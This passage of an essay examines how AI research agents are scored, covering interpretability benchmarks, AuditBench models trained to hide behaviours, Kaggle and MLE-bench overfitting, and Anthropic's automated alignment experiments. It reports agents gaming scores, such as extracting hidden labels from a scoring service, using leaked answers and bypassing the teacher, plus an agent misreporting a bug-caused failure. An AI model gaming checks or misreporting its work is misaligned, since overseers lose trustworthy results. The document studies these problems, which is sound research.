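| Average activations | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 86% |

Replacing the activations outside a circuit with zeros can give the circuit inputs unlike any in its training, so a correct circuit may break. Replacing them with averages preserves whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the presence of two names, so an incomplete circuit may still rely on information from the parts it leaves out. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value, the size of the components and the positions in the text. No two of the published methods it compares make all six choices the same way. An agent free to make these choices could raise its score without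 changing the circuit.

A circuit that contains the whole model is perfectly faithful but explains nothing, so the score must also reward small circuits. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does this by measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes and taking the area under the curve, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains. Suppose one method's circuits are 60%, 80% and 90% faithful at three equally spaced sizes, and another's are 20%, 70% and 100% faithful. The first method scores higher because its curve has an average height of 77.5%, compared with 65% for the second, even though the second method has the most faithful circuit.

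*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark with four tasks and five models. The best methods for finding circuits estimated each component's influence on the output or optimized a mask that selects which components to keep. Mask optimization comes close to training on the metric itself. Its success shows that it finds small sets of components that preserve the model's behaviour under one kind of ablation, but a researcher still has to work out what those components do.

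The benchmark's other track tests how well methods find where a model stores an intermediate value, such as the digit carried in an addition. The evaluator changes the value at the proposed location and checks whether the output changes as expected. In the 2025 shared task, methods that transformed the activations with non-linear functions scored much better. Part of that gain could be misleading, because a flexible enough transformation may compute the value from other information instead of finding where the model stores it.

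### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to separate them by splitting a layer's activations into a much larger set of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. It approximates the activations x as a weighted sum of feature directions d_j:

x̂ = b + Σ z_j · d_j

Here z_j is the strength of feature j and b is a constant. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total feature strength:

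loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |z_j|

If λ is 0.1, an SAE with a squared error of 4 and a total strength of 10 has a loss of 5, and so does one with a squared error of 2 and a total strength of 30. Because error and sparsity can each improve while the other gets worse, researchers compare reconstruction at equal sparsity. They usually report explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the activations.

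*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reconstructs activations well has found the right features. The researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

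The researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, an open language model, with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. These nearly matched fully trained SAEs on description scores (0.87 against 0.90), on classifying texts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). Calling these SAEs "random" would overstate how restricted they were, because one version let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random start stayed at 0.8 or above. Training could therefore determine up to 36% of the direction's squared length. Even so, a reward based on these scores would be almost as high for an SAE with little freedom to learn as for a fully trained one.

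Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings the features' description scores were similar, though the gap was wider for small models. As a control, they gave the trained model random numbers in place of each word's usual representation, and the scores fell almost to chance. A random network seems to preserve structure already present in the text. Features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. An agent rewarded only for features that are easy to describe could therefore do well by finding ones that respond to single words, without learning anything about the model's computation.

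### What the SAE benchmarks measure

*SAEBench* (2025) collects several tests of how useful sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are, because reconstruction and sparsity are not enough to measure this. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, separated concepts far better than others but reconstructed activations slightly worse, so it would have scored lower under a reward for reconstruction alone.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the benchmark's metrics. One of them, spurious correlation removal, begins with a classifier trained on biased data, such as examples in which all doctors are men. The evaluator disables the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. On artificial data with known features, a perfect SAE that used those features scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the evaluator disabled 500 features instead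 of the usual ten, better SAEs tended to score worse.

Another metric, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether disabling the features for one category damages the classifier for that category without damaging the others. At its usual setting, the score barely correlated with how closely an SAE's features matched the true ones. With 500 features disabled, both metrics fell as an SAE trained, so an agent could have raised its score by stopping training early.

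The most reliable metric trains classifiers on a few SAE features across 113 datasets. Two single scores need to differ by only 0.008 to be distinguished from noise. For one version of targeted probe perturbation, they need to differ by 0.083, nearly as much as the metric's average score of 0.094. But even the better metrics were poor at detecting small design changes, which are what a hill-climbing agent mostly produces. Chanin trained four similar SAEs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics detected a difference between the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other metrics, each seed ranked a different design first.

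Simpler methods had also matched or beaten SAEs in several studies. A *probe* is a small classifier that looks for a concept in a model's activations. Chanin cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which logistic-regression probes beat probes built on SAE features, even with little data, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data. Google DeepMind found a similar result on a safety-related task that year. In *AxBench* (2025), prompting and a simple average-difference method controlled model behaviour better than SAEs. Mueller and colleagues found SAE features no better than raw neurons for locating intermediate values.

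These comparisons are a strong objection to rewarding SAE scores without a simple baseline. They are weaker evidence against using SAEs for exploration, because an SAE can draw attention to a concept that nobody was looking for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a concept somebody has already thought of.

### Agents that hill-climb on interpretability scores

Known features give an agent a much clearer target. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the artificial data behind Chanin's audit. It contains 16,384 planted features, and one training run takes about 20 minutes on one GPU. The main score was F1, which here measures whether each SAE feature is active when the matching planted feature is:

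F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, with occasional human suggestions. The average similarity between learned and true directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Claude's most original change, drawn from a 2010 paper, was to have the SAE correct its first estimate of the active features using what that estimate failed to reconstruct. One correction worked best. With more than three, explained variance rose but the SAE matched the planted features less well, so an agent rewarded for reconstruction would have kept adding corrections.

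The researcher had treated 0.97, the score of a logistic-regression probe, as a ceiling. Bussmann replied that his own Claude agents had reached 0.989 by removing each active feature that didn't help reconstruction. Neither result shows an improvement on real language models. Bussmann hadn't tested his method on SAEBench, and Claude's correction seemed to break on real models at the strength that worked best on artificial data. At lower strengths, the researcher couldn't separate its effect from noise, and a proper test of one change could cost more than $1,000. He suspects that Claude partly fitted its methods to this one artificial dataset. Claude also reported that one idea had failed, although a bug had kept the experiment from testing it.

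Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, set agents a task on a real model. Given a concept, such as Portuguese, the agent searches 131,072 features of Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that represents it best. The agent writes its own test texts and sees how strongly features respond. The evaluator averages three scores:

- Rank is 100 · 2r_expert / (r_agent + r_expert), where r is a feature's average position when the evaluator sorts all features by their response to the concept.
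- Selectivity is 100 · (2 · AUROC − 1), with a minimum of zero. AUROC is the chance that a text with the concept activates the feature more than a text without it.
- Steering is the increase in the concept's presence in the model's output when the evaluator strengthens the feature, as a percentage of the judge's scale.

Across ten agents and 20 concepts, the best selectivity score was 92.9, compared with 98.9 for features that experts chose. The best steering score was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. A feature can respond to a concept without much affecting what the model writes, so the agents would have looked almost as good as the experts on selectivity alone.

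Some agents tested their candidates well. Claude Opus 5 rejected a supposed "cat" feature because it responded more strongly to "Copycat killer" than to sentences about cats. But on the Portuguese task, it submitted a feature that had responded more strongly to English text (4.50) than to Portuguese text (3.81). GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature matched the expert's on selectivity and beat it on steering, 88.8 to 85.0, but scored 64.2 overall to the expert's 95.0 because its average rank number was about 49 times higher. Whether that feature is worse depends on what a researcher wants it for. Like Claude in the SAE experiment, these agents searched with fixed weights.

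### Hidden behaviours with a known answer

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a language model and ask an agent to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Each model then received either weaker or stronger training not to confess.

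An investigating agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. A language model judged whether any guess was right:

success rate = runs with at least one correct guess / all runs

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool had the model continue many raw text passages outside the chat format, without looking at its internals. Tools that read or changed activations were less effective. On models trained from documents, with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse. Transcripts from Petri, an automated tool for behavioural audits, lowered the overall rate to 30.9%.

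A reward for finding the behaviour therefore does not specifically reward interpretability. That may be fine if the goal is to catch bad behaviour by any means. Interpretability tools did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this in one of 16 runs by chat and in eight with an SAE, but in 15 with prompting tools.

An agent allowed ten guesses could learn the list of 14 behaviours during training and submit any ten without investigating. If the behaviours were equally common, it would succeed 71% of the time (10/14), more often than the best tool. Allowing only one guess would cut this to 7%. The designer would also need to test the agent on behaviours it had not seen in training.

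### Do planted answers solve the problem?

Planted answers are useful because they test an explanation against a fact. Description scores and reconstruction errors can look good when nobody has learned anything, and Chanin needed artificial data with known features to show that a popular metric ranks a perfect SAE below flawed ones. Planted answers also let researchers repeat a test with new agents. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective, but people can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer.

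One objection is that planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones, or just different. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that emerges in ordinary training may be more diffuse. Some tools may also detect traces of how the problem was planted. When one model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. This helped lead the agent to the hidden behaviour, giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. A model that became biased through ordinary training might not produce such a clue.

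Artificial SAE data has a similar weakness, because its builders assume that activations are sums of separate features. Even under that assumption, results can depend on the details of the data. Across reasonable variations, the correlation between the spurious correlation removal score and true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10.

As with errors planted in papers, a correct discovery can go unrewarded. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks Llama already had, so an agent that reports one of these gets no credit.

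The objections are weaker when a planted task is used to reject bad methods. A method that can't find features in data built to suit it probably won't find them in a real model, though success on that data is much weaker evidence that it will. For training, a designer could plant behaviours in several ways and reserve one for the final test. How the behaviours were planted made a large difference in AuditBench. The raw-text tool reached 86.6% on models trained from documents with the weaker training against confession. On models trained from conversations with the stronger version, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

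## What Kaggle competitions show about work scored by outcome

Kaggle, a website that has run machine learning contests since 2010, also holds back part of each contest's test data for the final ranking. A company or university supplies the data and picks a metric, and contestants try to get the best score they can by a deadline. They compete for prize money, medals and reputation, but only the score decides the ranking. Kaggle's records therefore show what thousands of skilled people do when they work for a checkable outcome.

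### The public and the private leaderboard

Contestants get a training set with answers and a test set without them. They submit predictions for the whole test set, often up to five times a day. Kaggle randomly splits the test set into two parts and doesn't reveal which examples are in which part. It scores one part immediately and shows the result on a *public leaderboard*. Scores on the other part stay hidden until the contest ends, when they form the *private leaderboard* and determine the winner.

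The split exists because a contestant can learn the public answers from the scores alone. Suppose there are 1,000 public yes-or-no questions, and a contestant submits 200 sets of random answers over 40 days. About half of the sets will score slightly below 50%. The contestant reverses every answer in those sets, so all 200 are now slightly better than chance on the public questions, and takes a majority vote on each question. With k submissions and n public questions, the vote's accuracy on the public questions is about

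Φ(0.8 · √(k/n)) = Φ(0.8 · √(200/1,000)) ≈ 64%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the private questions, accuracy is still 50%. With 10,000 public questions, the same trick would reach only about 54.5%.

Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) notes that a private leaderboard protects the final ranking but leaves the public scores inflated. Their alternative updates a contestant's public score only when a submission clearly beats that contestant's previous best. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that this method can allow severe overfitting when the test set is small. Contestants may also overfit on purpose, to discourage rivals or to recover the public answers and use them as extra training data.

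Tuning to the public leaderboard usually hurts a team's final rank, as it did in a contest to detect the Higgs boson in particle-physics data. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), one team led the public leaderboard after adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, but finished eighth.

### How much contestants overfit

If contestants often did this, a heavily used public test would soon be worthless. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examines 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle had scored every submission on both the public and private parts of the test, so the researchers could compare the two scores. If contestants were overfitting, public scores would keep rising while private scores stalled.

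Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of this. In 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, public and private scores rose together. In most contests, the average difference between them was less than two percentage points, and the differences went in both directions, as they would by chance. The researchers then looked at the top 10% of submissions in the four accuracy contests with the most submissions. Two of these contests showed gaps of about one point, but in one of the two the private scores were higher.

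A stricter analysis estimated how often a random split of the test set would produce gaps as large as the observed ones. Many gaps were too large to be due to chance, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. But one of these contests had almost 200,000 test examples, enough to make even a tiny gap statistically significant.

Five accuracy contests had larger gaps, and all had unusual test sets. One had only 90 public examples, and two others had only 100 and 209 private examples. A fourth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The hosts of the fifth confirmed that its public and private parts differed systematically. Roelofs and colleagues report that contestants exploited such differences in some contests, and they suggest using at least 10,000 test examples. By contrast, the organisers of the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest,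 had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that the organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

A one-point gap can still reorder a leaderboard where hundreds of teams have similar scores. This matters little to a company that wants a good model, but a reward given only for first place would often go to the wrong team.

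Changes in the data did much more damage. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), which has not been peer reviewed, describes the M5 contest to forecast Walmart's sales. Many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, which raised their public scores because sales were growing. The growth didn't continue into the private test period. Some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply, and teams that hadn't used multipliers rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

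### Why reusing the test did so little harm

One explanation is that contestants' models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two equally good models, each 80% accurate, answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If they disagree on only 5% of the questions, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points, so chance tends to produce smaller gaps between them. Tests with many possible answers also help, because a random guess is rarely right, so its score reveals less about the correct answers.

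People also mostly try changes they have some reason to expect will work, unlike the contestant with 200 random submissions. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why AI research agents that query the same validation set many times also overfit so little, and looks for an explanation in compression. If a few words are enough to describe a winning method, it is the best of a relatively small number of possible methods, so its win owes less to luck.

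Kaggle's rules probably contributed too. Contestants knew that the private leaderboard would decide the prizes, so they had a reason to distrust their public scores. The daily submission limit also restricted what they could learn from those scores. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable, but their data can't settle this because the contests already had submission limits and a hidden final test.

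### What wins, and what other people use

Many successful contestants publish write-ups of their methods. Bönisch and Losaria used a language model to list the techniques in 4,419 of them, mostly by leading teams. The most common techniques included EfficientNet (an image-recognition network), LightGBM (a program for gradient-boosted trees), ensembles and data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by altering existing ones. A mention doesn't prove that a technique helped, since write-ups also describe failures. In contests with prizes of at least $10,000, the most common forum topic combined validation, the two leaderboards and *feature engineering*, or calculating more informative inputs from the raw data.

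Ensembles win because averaging several models cancels some of their errors. If m equally good models have errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, their average has an error variance of

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten models reduces the variance by 18%, and averaging 100 reduces it by 19.8%. The larger ensemble takes ten times as much compute to run, but it still ranks higher in a contest scored only on accuracy.

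The Netflix Prize, which predates Kaggle, is the standard example of a winning entry that went largely unused. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could reduce the error of its film-rating predictions by 10%. The team that won in 2009 had combined hundreds of models. Netflix never deployed the full ensemble, and its engineers explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy hadn't seemed worth the engineering effort. The company had also moved from posting DVDs to streaming, which changed what it needed from recommendations. It did adopt two of the 107 models in an ensemble that had won an interim prize.

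Simpler tools spread more widely. XGBoost, another program for gradient-boosted trees, became popular after the Higgs contest and dominated Kaggle from 2015 to 2017, before LightGBM largely replaced it. Both are fast and work on many kinds of tabular data. *Cross-validation* also became routine. A contestant might divide the training data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. This gives a score that doesn't depend on the public leaderboard. In the M5 contest, models that relied on cross-validation and didn't use multipliers held up better.

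Some contestants have won with leaked answers. In 2020 Kaggle disqualified the winners of a contest to predict how quickly animals on a Malaysian adoption site would find homes. They had collected hidden answers from the site and disguised them in their data. The cheating wasn't visible from the private leaderboard. Another contestant discovered it while studying the code to help the site use the winning model.

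Write-ups and shared code make such checks possible, but they don't raise a competitor's score. Kaggle encourages write-ups with recognition and sometimes extra money, and its rules generally require prize winners to hand over their code. An agent rewarded only for its private score would gain nothing by explaining its method.

### MLE-bench

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, turned 75 past Kaggle contests into a benchmark for AI agents. Kaggle often doesn't release the hidden answers, so the researchers usually set aside 10% of the public training data as a new test set. An agent has 24 hours and one GPU. It can check that its file is valid, but unlike a human contestant it gets no public score. A program then compares its result with the original private leaderboard and awards the medal that a person would have received:

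| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 |
| 250–999 | Top 100 | Top 50 | Top 10, plus one place per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10, plus one place per 500 teams |

In a competition with 2,000 teams, gold requires finishing in the top 14 and bronze requires finishing in the top 200. The main score is the share of attempts that win any medal. In 2024 the best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 16.9%.

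Since the contests are public, a model may have been trained on the winners' write-ups. Chan and colleagues compared each medal-winning program with up to 50 leading public solutions and found no plagiarism. GPT-4o did no better on contests whose web pages it seemed very familiar with. Its medal rate was 8.5% with the original contest descriptions and 8.4% after the researchers rewrote them to hide which contests they came from. These checks can't rule out that a model reuses a winner's general strategy, and the last two didn't test newer models.

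Medal rates have since risen steeply. The official leaderboard in the *MLE-Bench* code repository, whose latest entries date from February 2026, lists Disarray first. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for a later system. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested their system on 30 of the contests. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) tested a system called Arbor on the 22 easiest.

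| System | Contests | Any medal | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | 75 | 77.8% | 24 hours; used leaked test answers |
| Pro² Agent | 75 | 76.0% | 48 hours; a single run |
| MLEvolve | 75 | 61.3% | 12 hours |
| AIRA2 | 30 | 76.7% | 72 hours, eight GPUs |
| Arbor | 22 | 86.4% | Easiest contests only |

The benchmark's maintainers list four contests whose files reveal the answers. They mark entries that exploit such leaks, but only if the developers disclose it. The four contests can add at most 5.3 percentage points to a score, so these leaks could explain no more than a third of Disarray's lead over MLEvolve, which tied for the best unmarked result. One of the four is Yang and colleagues' pizza task, where the answers can be read from a data field. Their model apparently hadn't found that field, since its programs were far from perfect.

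On nine of the 75 contests, *Praxist* (2026) discarded the whole line of work behind its system's best attempt as suspect and substituted a clean submission. This lowered the system's medal on four of the nine.

Medals also measure performance poorly in some contests. In a contest to recognise cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams had perfect scores, so gold requires a perfect score. *MLE-World* (2026) notes that a score of 0.99996 beats 87.7% of entries but wins no medal. In its experiments, one way of choosing which ideas to test had a gold-medal rate 9.8 points higher than another, but ranked worse on average. The share of human entries beaten would be a more informative training reward than a medal, because it also rises when an agent improves from poor to average.

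### Choosing the final submission

MLE-bench has no public leaderboard, so an agent has to test its programs on data it has set aside, and it usually submits the one with the best validation score. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied how agents search on the benchmark. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that in those experiments, choosing by the hidden test score instead would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had often written a better program than the one they submitted. Performance could also fall during a longer search, which researchers had blamed on overfitting.

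Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this explanation. In one version of their system, agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. In the other, a separate program scored every attempt on the same hidden 10% of the data, and another hidden 10% decided the final submission. The table gives the average share of human entries that the submissions beat:

| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
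|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 71.8% | 76.0% |

Choosing by the score the agents had optimised and choosing by the unseen 10% gave only marginally different results. If the agents had overfitted the fixed data, the first method would have worked much worse. The earlier decline therefore probably came from inconsistent measurement, such as an easy validation split or a bug that produced a perfect score. This fits the Kaggle evidence, in which flawed test sets did more harm than reuse. The new procedure changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that longer searches may still overfit.

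### How far the evidence carries over

A Kaggle contest begins with a clear question, usable data and a metric. Chan and colleagues note that in AI research, finding these is often part of the problem. Success on Kaggle may not even carry over to more specialised contests. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia and colleagues (2026) gave agents medical imaging challenges, and most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile. Those agents used GPT-5 and other models that are no longer the strongest, so newer ones may do better.

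The evidence that people overfit little comes from contestants who cared about more than a high score. A contestant caught cheating can lose a prize and a professional reputation, and many are curious about why a method works. Gábor Melis, who won the Higgs contest, later led the re-tuning of the old LSTM, which no leaderboard would have rewarded. These motives are missing when a model is trained only on a leaderboard score, because an improvement that comes from luck or leakage earns the same reward as a real one.

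Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agents had fixed weights, but training an agent on the score could take thousands of rollouts, far more attempts than a person can make at five a day. If a developer computed the reward on Kaggle's private test data, each update would carry some information about the answers into the model's weights, and the private test would offer no more protection than the public one. To keep that protection, the developer would have to reserve some contests for final evaluation and never use their scores as a reward.

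## Alignment problems that have been given a score

In two experiments in 2026, Anthropic staff and research fellows turned alignment problems into contests like Kaggle's and had Claude models with fixed weights search for the highest score.

### A weak teacher and a stronger student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers working on *weak-to-strong supervision* study a small version of this problem, in which a weak language model takes the person's place. The weak model labels training examples, often incorrectly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. If the strong model just imitates the labels, it learns the mistakes too, but researchers hope that it already knows enough to do better than the weak model.

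In the April experiment, Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters, as the student. The student had to pick the better of two chat responses, or judge whether a mathematical solution or a computer program was correct. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

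The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on the true labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has a PGR of 0.23, and one that is right 79.4% of the time has a PGR of 0.97.

On the chat task, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in model calls and computing.

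This comparison favours the agents, because they could invent new methods while the researchers only tuned old ones. The agents also had unlimited submissions, so some of the 0.97 may come from selecting lucky seeds.

One of the agents' methods shows how a student can outdo its teacher. It treats each label as an unreliable report and combines it with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the strong model gives response A a 30% chance of being better, but the teacher picks A. On similar examples, the teacher picks A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

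(0.3 · 0.7) / (0.3 · 0.7 + 0.7 · 0.4) = 43%

The method therefore favors B over the teacher's label. It estimates the teacher's error rates without true labels, trains the student on the corrected labels, and repeats with the student's improved predictions. Its PGR on the chat task was 0.78.

### Where the methods carried over

Wen and colleagues tried two of the chat methods on the other tasks, where they could retune the settings but not change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the most effective method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied on the strong model's abilities before any training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics.

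The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that scored 0.78 on chat. If they are right, the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

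The label-correcting method failed because the model's predictions on the production data were too weak. If the strong model in the example had given A a 50% chance instead of 30%, the formula would give 64%, and the method would follow the teacher. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of getting predictions from the model would help. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says in its headline that the results "vanished in production". That overstates the result of testing one idea, although the trial gives no evidence of a practical benefit.

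### High scores without the teacher

Some agents got a high PGR by ignoring the teacher. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or found clues to which model had written each one. Agents also used the scoring service to work out some of the hidden labels. The researchers disqualified these entries but had predicted none of the hacks, and the agents found new ones after each repair.

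Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code data also worked on a second test set of different or harder problems. Testing on new problems therefore doesn't expose a shortcut if those problems contain the same patterns. The researchers used the chat task for the main search because it was harder to hack.

Running a program is a sensible way to check it, and counts as cheating here only because the experiment stands in for work that nobody can check so easily. PGR measures how accurate the student becomes, so the researchers have to separately enforce any rule about where the student's information came from.

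### Ten failures and a geometric mean

In August, Chen and colleagues closed several of these routes by scoring trained models instead of predictions and having a monitoring model read each method's code before it ran.

Each group of five agents worked on one of ten failures in a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), power seeking, privacy violations and hallucination. They also included complying with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and with prompt injections (instructions hidden in the data a model is processing).

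Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions c_1 to c_n:

score = (c_1 · c_2 · … · c_n)^(1/n)

With an ordinary average, a large gain on two benchmarks can make up for none on a third. With a geometric mean it can't, because multiplying by zero gives zero:

| Closed fractions | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
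| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The evaluator also gives zero if any benchmark falls below its starting score. In one side experiment on sycophancy, the best method closed 37.0% of the gap on one benchmark but only 1.1% on another, and its overall score was 4.5%.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

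Some hidden benchmarks were more demanding than others. The hidden test for prompt injection moved to an agent that uses tools, while the one for power seeking used new games from a benchmark the agents had already worked on. Chen and colleagues also required each hidden test to involve the same mechanism as the other tests for that problem. For deception, they wanted new cases of lying under pressure and treated lying on instruction as a different mechanism. The hidden tests therefore show that the methods work in new situations, but not that they fix related failures.

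In the detailed results, models' instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, including the winning deception method, although Anthropic's summary says that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities". Each drop was too small to fail the capability check. But if training had no real effect and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 tries. The check missed this pattern because it tested each method separately.

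### Climbing a single benchmark did not generalize

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents see only one benchmark. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the agents saw. On two other benchmarks that measured the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

The researchers repeated the test on jailbreaks with three larger teams, each working on a different benchmark. The teams proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453 of them. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. The researchers then ran each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks not used to develop it. For every team, scores improved on one benchmark and worsened on two, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

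The study's most useful result for anyone designing a reward is that a model's score on a single safety benchmark can rise a long way while the model becomes no safer on similar tests, and the score alone doesn't show when this is happening. The ablation covers only two of the ten failures, so it doesn't establish how many benchmarks are enough. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many as possible, because they found it hard to predict which benchmarks would generalize.

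### Audits by another model

For a final test, Chen and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model audits another. The auditor gets a description of a failure, invents a scenario that might provoke it, and talks to the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge. The selected methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

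The improvement was sometimes much smaller in three-turn audits than on the benchmarks. The best deception method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but in the audits, the deception method selected for testing lowered the score from about 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way to a perfect 1. The method selected for prompt injection lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way.

A high place on the leaderboard also mattered less than expected. A deception method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 in the audit, slightly better than the selected one, though the difference is within the noise. A mid-leaderboard method for prompt injection scored 2.5. In both cases, nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle. The researchers audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't tell whether ranking higher than that stops helping or helps less. If it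 stops helping, an agent rewarded for the benchmark score would spend half its effort on gains that don't carry over to conversation.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. After an average of 6.4 hours of search, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model calls, excluding GPUs, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

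The people had to submit a method without ever seeing a score, while an agent could see which benchmark had not improved and try again about 150 times. This difference matters a great deal because the score is a geometric mean, so one benchmark that fails to improve makes the whole score zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison of people and agents.

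Anthropic's figures for deception also need careful reading. In the summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. But the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals, while the 85% is an average over the winners of several long searches. According to the same summary, the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal. If that also refers to the gap closed, the best human proposal closed well over half of it.

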